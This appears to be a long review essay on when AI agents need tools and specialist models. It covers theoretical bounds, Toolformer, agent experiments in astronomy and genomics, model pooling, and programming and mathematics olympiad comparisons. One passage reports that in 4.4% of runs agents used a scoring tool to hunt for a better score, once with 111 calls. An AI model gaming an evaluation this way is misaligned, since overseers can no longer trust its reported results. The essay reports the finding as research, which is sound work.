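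The proof works because nobody can calculate the box's answers. That makes the box a fair stand-in for today's weather or a private database, but a poor one for Python. Lin and Xu present it as an idealised version of scrambling functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle carry out in writing. The same is true of any program whose inputs the model can see, so the argument for using a tool for pure computation has to be based on efficiency.

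Lin and Xu's second theorem deals with cost. Suppose a problem requires a check on every whole number from 1 to n. A program needs one loop, perhaps 30 tokens long, and a larger n adds only a few digits. Written reasoning has to go through the checks one at a time. At ten tokens a check, the costs are:

| n | Written out | As a program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 tokens | about 30 tokens |
| 10,000 | 100,000 tokens | about 30 tokens |
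| 10,000,000 | 100 million tokens | about 30 tokens |

Lin and Xu allowed 16,384 tokens per answer in their experiments, which would run out at about n = 1,600. A higher limit would allow larger problems, but under any limit, some problems are large enough to need a program because the written version no longer fits and the program still does.

The comparison assumes that both versions use the same algorithm, so it doesn't apply when a model finds a shorter one. To add the numbers from 1 to n, for example, a model can write n(n+1)/2 and skip the loop. The program must also return a short result, because whatever it prints goes back into the context and uses tokens. Lin and Xu give a system of 1,000 linear equations as another case in which one line of code is enough, but that holds only if the million coefficients are already in a file. The count excludes processor time.

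In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which tools let a model compute something it otherwise could not. Their models are recurrent, which means they carry a fixed amount of working memory from one token to the next. If a tool has a finite memory and a finite list of commands and replies, an engineer could build it into the model by adding a little working memory. For example, a tool that only remembers whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones would take about one extra bit. But if the tool is an unlimited tape that the model can read and write, the combination can compute anything a computer can.

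Zubić and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two strings of n bits are the same. Without a tool, the model needs at least 2ⁿ internal states, while one small fixed model with a tape can compare strings of any length. But 2ⁿ states are just n bits of memory, so a million-bit string would take 125 kilobytes. By this standard, an eight-digit calculator adds nothing new in principle. This calculation leaves out the size of the rules an engineer would have to build in, and Zubić and colleagues say their proofs do not show whether training would find such a model. They also leave transformers as controllers for later work.

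Experiments support the claim about efficiency. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and tested it on 512 hard competition problems. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 82% at least once, compared with 68% for a text-only model. It was still about 9 points ahead on the problems that depended least on computation. Some of the gap may come from training, because the tool-using model had gone through reinforcement learning and the text-only model in this comparison appears to be the original Qwen3-8B.

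On *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of 329 combinatorial problems, access to Python raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score from 18.5% to 70.5%. Allowing more written reasoning could partly replace tool calls, as one would expect if the tool mainly saves tokens.

### Tables, rules and facts

A tool might also save memory. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) analyses a model that has to say whether a statement such as 237 + 321 = 558 is true, where the two numbers being added are between 0 and M − 1. It measures how many bits of information about its particular training examples the trained model must hold. The paper claims that, without a tool, any learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy must hold a number of bits at least proportional to M³. With a tool that checks sums exactly, it needs to hold none.

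The proof for learners without the tool uses a 2021 theorem by Gavin Brown and colleagues, which shows that some learners must memorise an amount of information proportional to their number of training examples. The number of possible statements grows as M³, and for numbers of up to three digits it is about 2 billion. The proof for learners with the tool is simpler. A learner that can call an exact checker can ignore its training examples, so its parameters need not contain any information about them.

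But the truth of all 2 billion statements depends only on the sums of a million pairs of numbers, and column-by-column addition gives all of those sums. A learner that started with this method could ignore its examples and still answer perfectly, so the bound cannot hold for every learner, contrary to the lemma. Kang and colleagues themselves call the setting simplified and idealised.

GPT-6.1 Sol correctly added most of Mohsenvand's pairs of 300-digit numbers. No model could store a table of the roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ possible pairs, so the model must have learned some procedure for adding.

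The bound may still describe how very small models behave. Kang and colleagues asked two small Llama models to check calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop. This fits the memory explanation, but longer calculations also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

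The argument is much stronger for facts that follow no rule, such as where a person was born. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can hold in its weights. For example, if each of a million people could have been born in any of 200 countries, recording their birthplaces takes about 7.6 million bits. A model that stores 16 bits per parameter would need at least about 480,000 parameters to hold them, and twice as many for twice as many people. A model that can query a database only has to learn how to write the query, so its size can stay the same however many people there are.

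The group's experiments followed this pattern. In slides of the same title from March, Odonnat (2026) shows that when small models memorise facts, the model size needed for 95% recall grows in proportion to the number of facts, but with a database it levels off. The memorising models needed fewer parameters when the facts were correlated. This supports the objection about sums, since a rule is an extreme form of correlation.

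A frontier model's recall of a fact may depend less on the model's total capacity than on how often the fact appeared in training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references and found that recall rose with model size and topic frequency. The gains from size were mostly on rarer topics. As models grow, a lookup tool becomes less necessary for well-known facts, but some facts will always be too rare or too recent to be stored in the weights.

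### Fallible tools and badly timed calls

A calculator or a database lookup can be treated as exact, but a DNA model or a tumour detector is sometimes wrong. Lin and Xu argue informally that their result still holds when tools are noisy, because a search engine with changing results still gives a model text it could not have guessed. That is true, but a specialist's mistakes are also text the model would not have produced by itself, so a tool can widen the range of possible answers without making more of them right.

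Kang and colleagues prove that making a fallible checker reject more wrong answers raises final accuracy, provided it still accepts right answers as often as before. In their simple setting, a model gives the right answer half the time, makes several attempts, and keeps one that the checker has accepted, if there is one. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers, four attempts give an accuracy of 68% when it rejects 60% of wrong answers and 85% when it rejects 90%. With the weaker checker, no number of attempts can raise accuracy above 69%.

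A stricter checker can lower the ceiling if it also rejects more right answers. For example, the ceiling falls from 69% to 65% if a stricter checker rejects 70% of wrong answers but accepts only 55% of right ones. In the paper's experiments, a code-based check improved a small model's results in most areas of mathematics but made them worse in geometry.

An agent also has to call the tool at the right time. The proofs compare what a model could do with and without a tool, so they assume it can use the tool well. On one competition problem, Lin and Xu's model made no code call in 4 of 16 attempts. After they changed training to reward early calls, it used code in all 16, and the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Average accuracy on the whole test hardly changed. Houliston's group found a similar delay in learning. Their models memorised small databases at first and learned to write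 general queries only when there were more facts.

The proofs also do not cover the quality of the reasoning around a tool call. Megagon's *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning* summarises a study accepted for a 2026 conference. In that study, tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points, but when judges compared the reasoning, models without tools won up to 41.5% more often. This matters to anyone who has to check the reasoning before approving an answer.

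Whether a specialist tool helps can depend on the agent's judgement. Suppose the backbone is right 80% of the time, the specialist 70%, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right in 94% of cases, so an agent that always knew which to trust would score 94%. An agent that always deferred to the specialist would score 70%, worse than the 80% it would score without one. How close a real agent gets to 94% depends on how well it recognises wrong answers, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

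## Controlled experiments on agents with specialist tools

Researchers can directly test whether an agent can identify when a tool will help and detect when the tool is wrong. Tests in 2023 used calculators and search engines, while more recent ones use trained specialist models.

### How a model learned when a call helps

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering model. People wrote only a handful of example calls for each tool. The model produced the rest of its training data itself:

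1. GPT-J read ordinary web text and inserted calls where one might fit.
2. A program ran each call and recorded the result.
3. The program measured how well GPT-J predicted the next five tokens with and without the result, and kept the call only if the result helped enough.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls written in.

The test in step 3 is:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

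L⁺ is the loss on those five tokens when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Using the lower one ensures that the result itself helped, not just the wording of the question. The researchers set the threshold τ separately for each tool.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, for example, the loss fell by 2.08 when a call just before the figure returned "6,853 km". In another sentence, which said that 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward, the model divided 85 by 23, which is meaningless, and the loss rose by 0.02. The filter also made mistakes. A search for "Fast train success" returned a 1971 pop song unrelated to the text, yet it lowered the loss by 0.92.

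To separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra training, Schick's group also tested the trained model with its tool calls blocked. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 40.4% with calls and 14.8% without them. The original GPT-J scored 7.5%, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the calculator. Wikipedia search helped much less on trivia questions, raising the score from 46.7% to 48.8%. GPT-3 scored 65.9% on the same questions. The search engine was crude, and the model could not rephrase a query that had failed.

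The model was also somewhat selective about when to call a tool. In a test of completing factual statements, it called a tool on 40% of them when the researchers let it call only if a call was its most likely next token. It completed 44% of the remaining statements correctly, compared with 35% of all statements when it could not call tools, so it had tended to call on statements it was less likely to complete correctly alone. When the researchers loosened the rule, it called on 98% of the statements and lost this selectivity, but its overall score rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. Calling almost every time worked better because the question-answering tool was more accurate than GPT-J. With a tool less accurate than GPT-J, it would lower the score.

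Apart from the search engine, tools barely helped models with fewer than about 775 million parameters. Schick and colleagues also allowed only one call per input, so the model could not pass one tool's output to another, and the filter ignored how much computation a call required. Agents can now do much more. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, an agent averaged 24 to 45 tool calls per run, depending on the task. It read error messages, rewrote its code, and worked out from the documentation how to run a specialist tool.

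### Four scientific tasks

Wiedmann's group gave each agent a private workspace with a graphics processor and several published specialist models, each with a short description and links to its paper and code. The agent had to choose a model, prepare the data and write the program to run it, because none of the models was provided as a ready-made tool call.

The agents were tested on four tasks. In the two astronomy tasks, they estimated the redshift of galaxies from images (the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to judge its distance) and answered multiple-choice questions. In the two biology tasks, they recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene, and predicted which parts of an RNA molecule pair up when it folds.

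| | Redshift | DNA promoters | RNA folding | Astronomy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 20 images | 613 sequences | 300 sequences | 152 questions |
| Specialist | AstroCLIP | DNABERT-2 | RiNALMo | AstroSage-8B |
| Backbone alone | −2.701 | −0.030 | 0.000 | 0.967 |
| Specialist, run correctly | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.671 |
| Agents' mean score | −0.109 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.685 |
| Share of gap closed | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.854 | not defined |
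| Runs finished in time | 76% | 89% | 62% | 95% |

The tasks use different scoring scales, but 1 is a perfect score on all of them. The experimenters varied five settings:

- what they told the agent about the specialist (nothing, its name, its name and how to load it, or a full recipe)
- whether the backbone wrote out its reasoning, and whether the reasoning stayed in the context
- how firmly the instructions told the agent to check its answer, in four degrees
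- the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes)
- the backbone (one of three Qwen3.5 models, with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters)

That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The group ran each one five times on every task, for 8,640 runs in all.

To compare tasks, the group calculated how much of the distance between the backbone and the specialist an agent covered:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

G is calculated as (S − B) / (R − B), where S is the agent's score, B is the score of the backbone answering directly, and R is the specialist's score when the researchers ran it themselves. G is 0 if the agent only matches its backbone and 1 if it matches the specialist. For the DNA task, G = (0.625 + 0.030) / (0.746 + 0.030) = 0.844. For RNA folding, G = 0.628 / 0.735 = 0.854.

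On the two genomics tasks, agents that finished obtained about 85% of the benefit the specialist could offer. The averages exclude runs that hit the time limit, a serious omission for RNA folding, where 38% of runs did. If unfinished runs count as obtaining none of the benefit, the figure drops to about 53% for RNA and about 75% for DNA.

The baseline also limits the experiment's evidence that specialists are needed. The backbone alone had no code, web access or example data, and no configuration gave an agent all three without the specialist. G therefore measures the combined effect of the specialist and these other resources. On the DNA task, for example, an agent without DNABERT-2 might have trained a simple classifier on the labelled sequences. The experiment doesn't show how close that classifier would have come to DNABERT-2's performance.

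### A misleading average on redshift

The agents did badly on redshift, although a G of 0.75 looks only slightly worse than the genomics results. The score here is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for guessing the average redshift for every galaxy, and negative for anything worse than that guess.

The backbone alone scored −2.701, which means its squared errors were 3.7 times those from always guessing the average redshift. Because this score is so low, the gap to the specialist is large, at 3.454. An agent that ignored the images and always guessed the average would have scored 0 and closed 2.701 / 3.454, or 78%, of the gap. The real agents scored slightly worse, at −0.109, and closed 75%.

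Measuring the agents' progress toward the specialist from the simple guess is fairer than measuring it from the backbone. Measured this way, the agents closed about 84% of the gap on DNA and 85% on RNA, but −14% on redshift, meaning they scored below the simple guess. More than half of the finished redshift runs failed to reach an R² of 0.25. The test had only 20 galaxies, so the specialist's own score of 0.753 is also a rough estimate.

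The average combines two very different groups of runs:

| What the agent knew | Mean R², 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | −0.429 | −0.441 | −0.713 |
| The specialist's name | −0.514 | −0.519 | −0.516 |
| Its name and how to load it | −0.605 | −0.560 | −0.380 |
| The full recipe | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

Agents with the full recipe matched the specialist exactly in every run they finished. The others mostly did worse than the simple guess. Agents that knew only the task scored even lower when they had more time, probably because they spent it on a wrong approach.

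### Information about the tool

The agents had little trouble choosing a specialist. On the redshift task and the two genomics tasks, they ran the right one in 95% to 99% of runs and almost never ran a wrong one. Running it correctly was much harder. The redshift recipe shows why:

1. Adjust the brightness of the raw image and crop it to the centre.
2. Pass it through AstroCLIP, which turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers.
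3. Compare that list with ready-made lists for 126,907 galaxies of known redshift, and find the 64 most similar.
4. Average their redshifts, giving more weight to the closest matches.

If the agent skips step 1, AstroCLIP still runs without an error message, but it produces almost the same list for every galaxy. Testing the method on the known galaxies would not reveal the mistake, because their lists were already prepared correctly.

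The group measured the importance of each setting as the difference in mean G between its best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. This ratio was between 1.5 and 1.9 for information on the three tasks where the specialist was better. For backbone size, it was 0.7 on DNA, 0.2 on redshift and 1.3 on RNA. More information also made runs cheaper and shorter, and made the agents' predictions of their own scores more accurate.

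Part of this result is unsurprising, since the full recipe contains the solution and the agent only has to carry it out. But someone who knows the specialist tool has to supply that knowledge in some form. An engineer could write the recipe as ordinary code and give the agent a single function that takes an image and returns a redshift. The experiment deliberately left out such functions, so its redshift results reflect the difficulty of operating research software more than the value of a well-packaged tool.

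Telling agents to check their work had almost no effect. The share of runs that compared answers with reference data rose from 19% with no instruction to 22% with the firmest one, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two backbones a tool that scored the current answer against the true one. The medium Qwen model closed 92% of the gap on average, up from 82%, and Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another developer, closed 89%, up from 87%. In 4.4% of runs, agents used the tool to search for a better score, making 111 calls in one case, but this barely affected the averages. The result supports de Macedo's view that an instruction is a weaker control than a component that does the checking. The tool's gains are an upper bound for checkers in real use, which would not have the true answers.

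### Deferring to a weaker specialist

On the 152 astronomy questions, the agents would have done better to ignore the specialist, AstroSage. The backbone alone answered 96.7% correctly and AstroSage 67.1%. Yet the agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%, about what they would have scored by always deferring to it. They averaged about 104 correct answers, compared with 147 for the backbone alone.

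As agents, the small and medium Qwen models averaged 62.6% and 70.7%, but the large one reached only 71.5%. Giving agents the recipe for running AstroSage lowered accuracy from about 71% to 61.7%, although the recipe was the most useful information on the other tasks. With a tool that scored its answers, the medium model's average rose only from 70.7% to 72.5%, even though it used the tool in 92% of its runs and could see that its answers were often wrong.

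Wiedmann's group suggests that agents may assume a specialist knows better, or that they explore too little to find out. The set-up may also have encouraged agents to use the specialists. The standing instructions mentioned tasks that need "domain expertise you might not already have", and at three of the four information levels the agent also received the name of the specialist associated with the task. But the instructions also said that the specialist models might be irrelevant and that deciding whether to use them was part of the job. Almost all agents that received no extra information still used AstroSage.

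GPT-J had learned when to call tools from evidence about whether earlier calls had helped. The agents in these experiments mostly had a description of the specialist, but no comparison between its answers and their own. A developer could provide that comparison by testing both the backbone and the specialist on a few dozen questions with known answers before the agent starts work. A gap of 30 points would show up clearly in a sample of that size. The developer would need to repeat the test after every change of backbone, because general models can overtake a specialist, as they have overtaken AstroSage.

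### A different backbone, a different bottleneck

The group repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, using 144 configurations per task because it was testing only one backbone. Sonnet 5 used the tools most carefully: on the three tasks where the specialist was better, it made 14 tool calls per run against 31 for the largest Qwen model, and about a fifth as many of its calls failed. It also predicted its own score more accurately. Yet it closed slightly less of the gap, 83% against 87%, and it averaged 67.9% on the astronomy questions, so it too relied on the weaker specialist.

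For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most, scoring between 1.6 and 1.9 on the same measure of importance. Information came second, scoring 0.5 on the DNA task, 1.3 on the redshift task and 1.7 on the RNA task. For the largest Qwen model, the time limit scored 0.5 or less on every task. Faster text generation does not explain the difference, because Claude took fewer steps per minute and spent 73% of its time waiting for code to run.

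Settings tuned for one backbone may therefore not suit another. Confirming a difference of a few points between configurations also takes many repeated runs. With five runs each, the 95% margin of error on a configuration's mean R² in the redshift task was about ±0.7, nearly as large as the gap between the simple guess and the specialist.

### Are small specialist language models worth adding?

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models trained further on one field, such as AstroSage for astronomy, can answer questions that general models can't. It compared a general 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a physics specialist and a chemistry specialist that other developers had built from the same base. The general model did at least as well as the specialists in every field of science, and its lead was clearest in physics and chemistry.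 Each specialist answered some questions that the general model missed, but these were spread fairly evenly across all fields rather than concentrated in its own.

The same pattern appeared when the physics specialist and another chemistry model were compared with a general model from a different family. These models are small, and the physics specialist dates from 2024, so the result does not rule out a benefit from fine-tuning larger models or models in other fields, such as medicine.

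Marjanović and colleagues also tested whether a system performs better when it uses several models. They collected five answers per question from each of 23 language models on three hard science tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of questions written by experts. They then formed pools of 3 to 20 models and combined the models in three ways: sending each question to the model that seemed most suitable, taking the most common answer, or having another language model choose the best answer.

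A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model in the pool gives one, always does better with a larger pool. The real selectors usually did worse as the pool grew, and most pools scored lower than their best single model. As with a backbone and a fallible specialist, a larger pool helps only if the system can identify the right answer.

Accurate models also tended to get the same questions right, so combining them helped less than one would expect from the number of models. Asking one strong model several times worked better. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best single model scored 29.4% with one answer, 32.2% with a vote among five answers, and 36.5% when the judge chose among the five. The few mixed pools that beat their best member mostly contained models from one family, such as Google's Gemma 4.

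The researchers switched off all tools, so these results apply only to language models that answer without them. The results fit Wang and colleagues' earlier observation that a tool adds little if it is just another language model. In the experiment by Wiedmann's group, the useful specialists were trained on galaxy images, DNA and RNA, which the backbones handled very poorly on their own. The specialist that did harm was trained on text in a language the backbone could also handle.

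### Specialists as teachers

Distillation is another way to use specialists. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate five desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. One model generated increasingly difficult practice tasks. The agents attempted them, and a second model judged each step using the full record of the attempt. Training then made the good steps more likely and the bad ones less likely.

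The group compared several ways of covering all five programs, starting each time from the same model of 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3% |
| One model trained on all five programs together | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, one per program | 32.2% |
| One model trained to imitate the specialists | 27.9% |
| The same, then trained further on all five programs | 34.5% |

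The merged model did better than both the set of five specialists and a general model trained directly, overall and on each of the five programs. After imitating 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists, it was still behind the directly trained model. It took the lead only after practising on all five programs itself.

The merged model's lead over the specialists is small. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 136 tasks, of which the merged model would have solved about three more, averaged over three runs. Its training also included the specialists' training plus two further stages, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. The tasks were short, each taking a human expert fewer than 20 steps. The scores date from August 2025 and are a poor guide to what computer-using agents can do today, but they do support the idea that a developer may benefit from training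 narrowly first, even when the final product is a single general model.

### A specialist pipeline against general coding agents

Expert knowledge can also go into the harness. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that turns business process diagrams into agents. A diagram might show that an online shop must check payment before it reserves stock. The pipeline reads the steps from the diagram, has a language model write and test the code for one step at a time, and fits the pieces into a fixed template. It gives the model only the information needed for the current step.

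One experiment compared an agent that had specialist tools with Roo and Cline, two general coding agents that received the same diagrams and used the same language model but planned the work themselves. Each of the three systems had to produce ten working agents for each of ten processes. The researchers then ran the 300 finished agents on more than 30,000 test cases.

| | Specialist pipeline | Cline | Roo |
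|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens to build one agent | 49,000 | 1,029,000 | 1,484,000 |
| Output tokens to build one agent | 5,800 | 15,400 | 17,400 |
| Attempts needed for 100 working agents | 117 | 117 | 137 |
| Rounds of repair per working agent | 0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Runs judged to follow the process | 54.7% | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Runs with exactly the right tool calls | 57.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| Wrong or missing tool calls per run | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

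The pipeline used 21 times fewer input tokens than Cline and 30 times fewer than Roo. The saving in money may be smaller, because a general agent resends much of the same text every round and some providers charge less for repeated text. Such discounts cut the bill for Claude Sonnet 5 by about 60% in the experiment by Wiedmann's group. The token difference is still good evidence for the second sense of "need", in which a general system can do the job but at a much higher cost.

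The evidence for better results is weaker. The pipeline's agents followed the process in 3 percentage points more runs than Cline's and 12 points more than Roo's, but a language model judged this, and its judgements look unreliable at this level of detail. Any run with exactly the right tool calls should also count as following the process, yet the pipeline's rate of exact tool calls is 3 points higher than its rate of following the process. That inconsistency is as large as its lead over Cline. The pipeline's advantage in exact tool calls, 9 points over Cline and 20 over Roo, is more convincing, and so is its lower number of errors.

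Borman and colleagues built the pipeline and the ten test processes, and they ran the general agents with default settings. They acknowledge that better instructions might have helped the general agents, though their first attempts to constrain these agents made the output worse. They did not remove parts of the pipeline one by one, so it is unclear whether the template, the limited context or the division into steps produced the gains. The comparison also leaves out the hours that engineers spent designing the pipeline. Those hours are easier to justify for a company that builds hundreds of agents than for one that builds a single agent.

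All three systems built agents that broke the process in nearly half or more of their runs. Every process in the test was deterministic, so the diagram and the inputs fixed each step in advance. The team points out that an ordinary program could have executed these processes, but they chose language-model agents because real customers change their minds and supply incomplete information. Where the order of steps is fixed and must not vary, however, a conventional program that enforces it would be a better use of a narrow tool than a pipeline that writes instructions for another language model.

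### From benchmark to daily use

Every experiment here used an answer key, or a model trained to act as judge, to score the results. In daily use, an agent rarely has an answer key. A scientist who gives an agent new galaxy images would see a list of plausible redshifts and the agent's own estimate of their accuracy, which for the Qwen models was too optimistic on average. The scientist could not tell from this output whether the agent had skipped the brightness adjustment.

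The specialists' tasks were also easier than they would be in a working laboratory. Wiedmann and colleagues took each test from the paper that introduced the specialist, so the data were of the kind its developers had chosen. Images from a different telescope could make AstroCLIP less accurate, and the agent would have to notice. The researchers also installed each specialist and the software it needed, which in practice somebody has to redo as programs and operating systems change. In other ways, the test was harder than real work. A laboratory could give an agent a whole night for the RNA task instead of 20 minutes, and package the specialist so that the agent didn't have to write the code.

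As with the multiplication tests, even a perfect score would not rule out rare errors. An agent that classified all 613 DNA sequences correctly could still have a true error rate of about 0.5%, which may be acceptable for a first search through a genome but not for braking a car.

Mistakes in these benchmarks also have no effect beyond a lower score, whereas in driving or trading they change the situation the system has to deal with next. When a car drifts out of its lane, the system has to act on a view that may be rare in its training data, and when part of a large order trades, it moves the price for the rest. Measuring how often a system recovers from its own errors requires a closed-loop test, in a realistic simulator or under supervision in the real world.

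## Before-and-after comparisons in mathematics, programming and puzzles

Contests keep much the same rules from year to year, so researchers can compare a specialised system with a later general-purpose model. Sutton made this kind of comparison for chess and Go, and newer ones exist for programming, mathematics and puzzle games. Developers usually also changed the training, the computing power or the number of attempts between the two systems.

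### Programming: o1-ioi and o3

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school students have ten hours to write programs that solve six problems. Each problem has subtasks worth points. The contest's computer runs each submission on hidden tests, and a contestant may make up to 50 submissions per problem.

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, which OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes in detail. It was the company's general reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

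1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote code to generate random test inputs and code to check that the inputs were valid. The system kept 256 inputs.
3. The system ran all the programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public examples. The engineers had tuned the weights on earlier olympiads.
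5. It submitted up to 50 programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI later ran its newer general model, o3, on the same six problems without this procedure. It had o3 write 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
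| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation spent | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points, so it had generated enough correct programs for gold but could not reliably identify them. Choosing submissions with the hand-designed procedure instead of at random gained 57 points, a little over a quarter of the 206 points gained by submitting everything.

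o3 did some of this testing on its own. On problems where it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. Nobody had programmed this step. The general model had taken over a job that engineers had previously done by hand, although it still needed a tool that runs code.

Besides changing the selection procedure, OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, though the data ended before the contest. It also ran o3 after the event, whereas o1-ioi competed live. The comparison shows that a strong enough model can win gold without hand-designed selection. The paper gives no score for o3 with the old procedure, so it is unclear whether such selection would still help.

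Ratings on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the steps more clearly:

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised the rating by 541 points. Of these, 285 came from a filter that discarded any program that failed the public examples, a check an engineer could write in a few lines. The more elaborate grouping and ranking added only 122 points. Moving to o3 then added 510, nearly as much as all the specialisation.

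Developers with weaker models still use hand-designed selection. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) described another specialised pipeline, which combines further training on programming problems with repeated rounds of correction. For a team that cannot train a model as strong as the best commercial ones, specialisation may be the affordable way to reach a similar score.

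### Mathematics: from formal search to plain language

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), two specialised systems from Google DeepMind (2024) together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved the other three.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a program to check one by one. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers had a computer translate mathematical problems into 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. Lean accepted or rejected every attempt, so nobody had to mark them.

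AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry to derive everything that follows from the known facts. If the engine could not reach the conclusion, the language model proposed an extra point or line, and the engine tried again. Several searches ran in parallel and shared their results. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor. Its formal language could express only 88% of the problems, so most of those it failed to solve were ones that could not be entered into the system.

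A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level while working in ordinary mathematical prose.

| | Specialised systems, 2024 | General models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Input | People translated the problems into formal language | The official wording |
| Time | Several days for the hardest | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
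| Proofs | Formal | Written in English |
| Who can check them | A program | A mathematician |

The problems were different in the two years, so the extra one solved means little. The time limit is also less strict than it looks, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. The general models still had some specialised help, since Google DeepMind gave its model worked solutions to learn from and general advice on olympiad problems. But they no longer needed people to translate the problems, and they did not use a search program built around formal proofs.

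The two approaches have since moved closer together. In a July 2025 chat archived by the Lean community (2025), Justin Asher described a shift from AlphaZero-style search over formal proofs towards teaching language models to write Lean themselves. A similar change took place in geometry. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, an agent that solved 44 of 50 olympiad problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, including every one that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved. It used 13,000 training examples, about 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. InternGeometry still relied on a symbolic engine, though, and most of its failures were on problems that such engines cannot express.

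Specialised solvers improved too. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, which uses hand-written rules instead of a neural network to choose which extra points to add to a diagram. It solved 28 of 30 olympiad problems, and the geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 within 20 seconds each. Adding points at random solved 25 of the 30, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry, so the symbolic engine must have been responsible for most of AlphaGeometry's success. A general model can now solve many of these problems unaided, but a narrow program may still need less computation.

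### Replacing the solver and replacing the checker

AlphaProof was a solver, a system that produces answers, and it relied on Lean to check them. The general models of 2025 replaced only the solver. Mathematicians marked the models' olympiad proofs, which was practical for a handful of short ones.

It was much less practical in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased general model. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company had posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had included Lean versions of many of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, put it at about a third.

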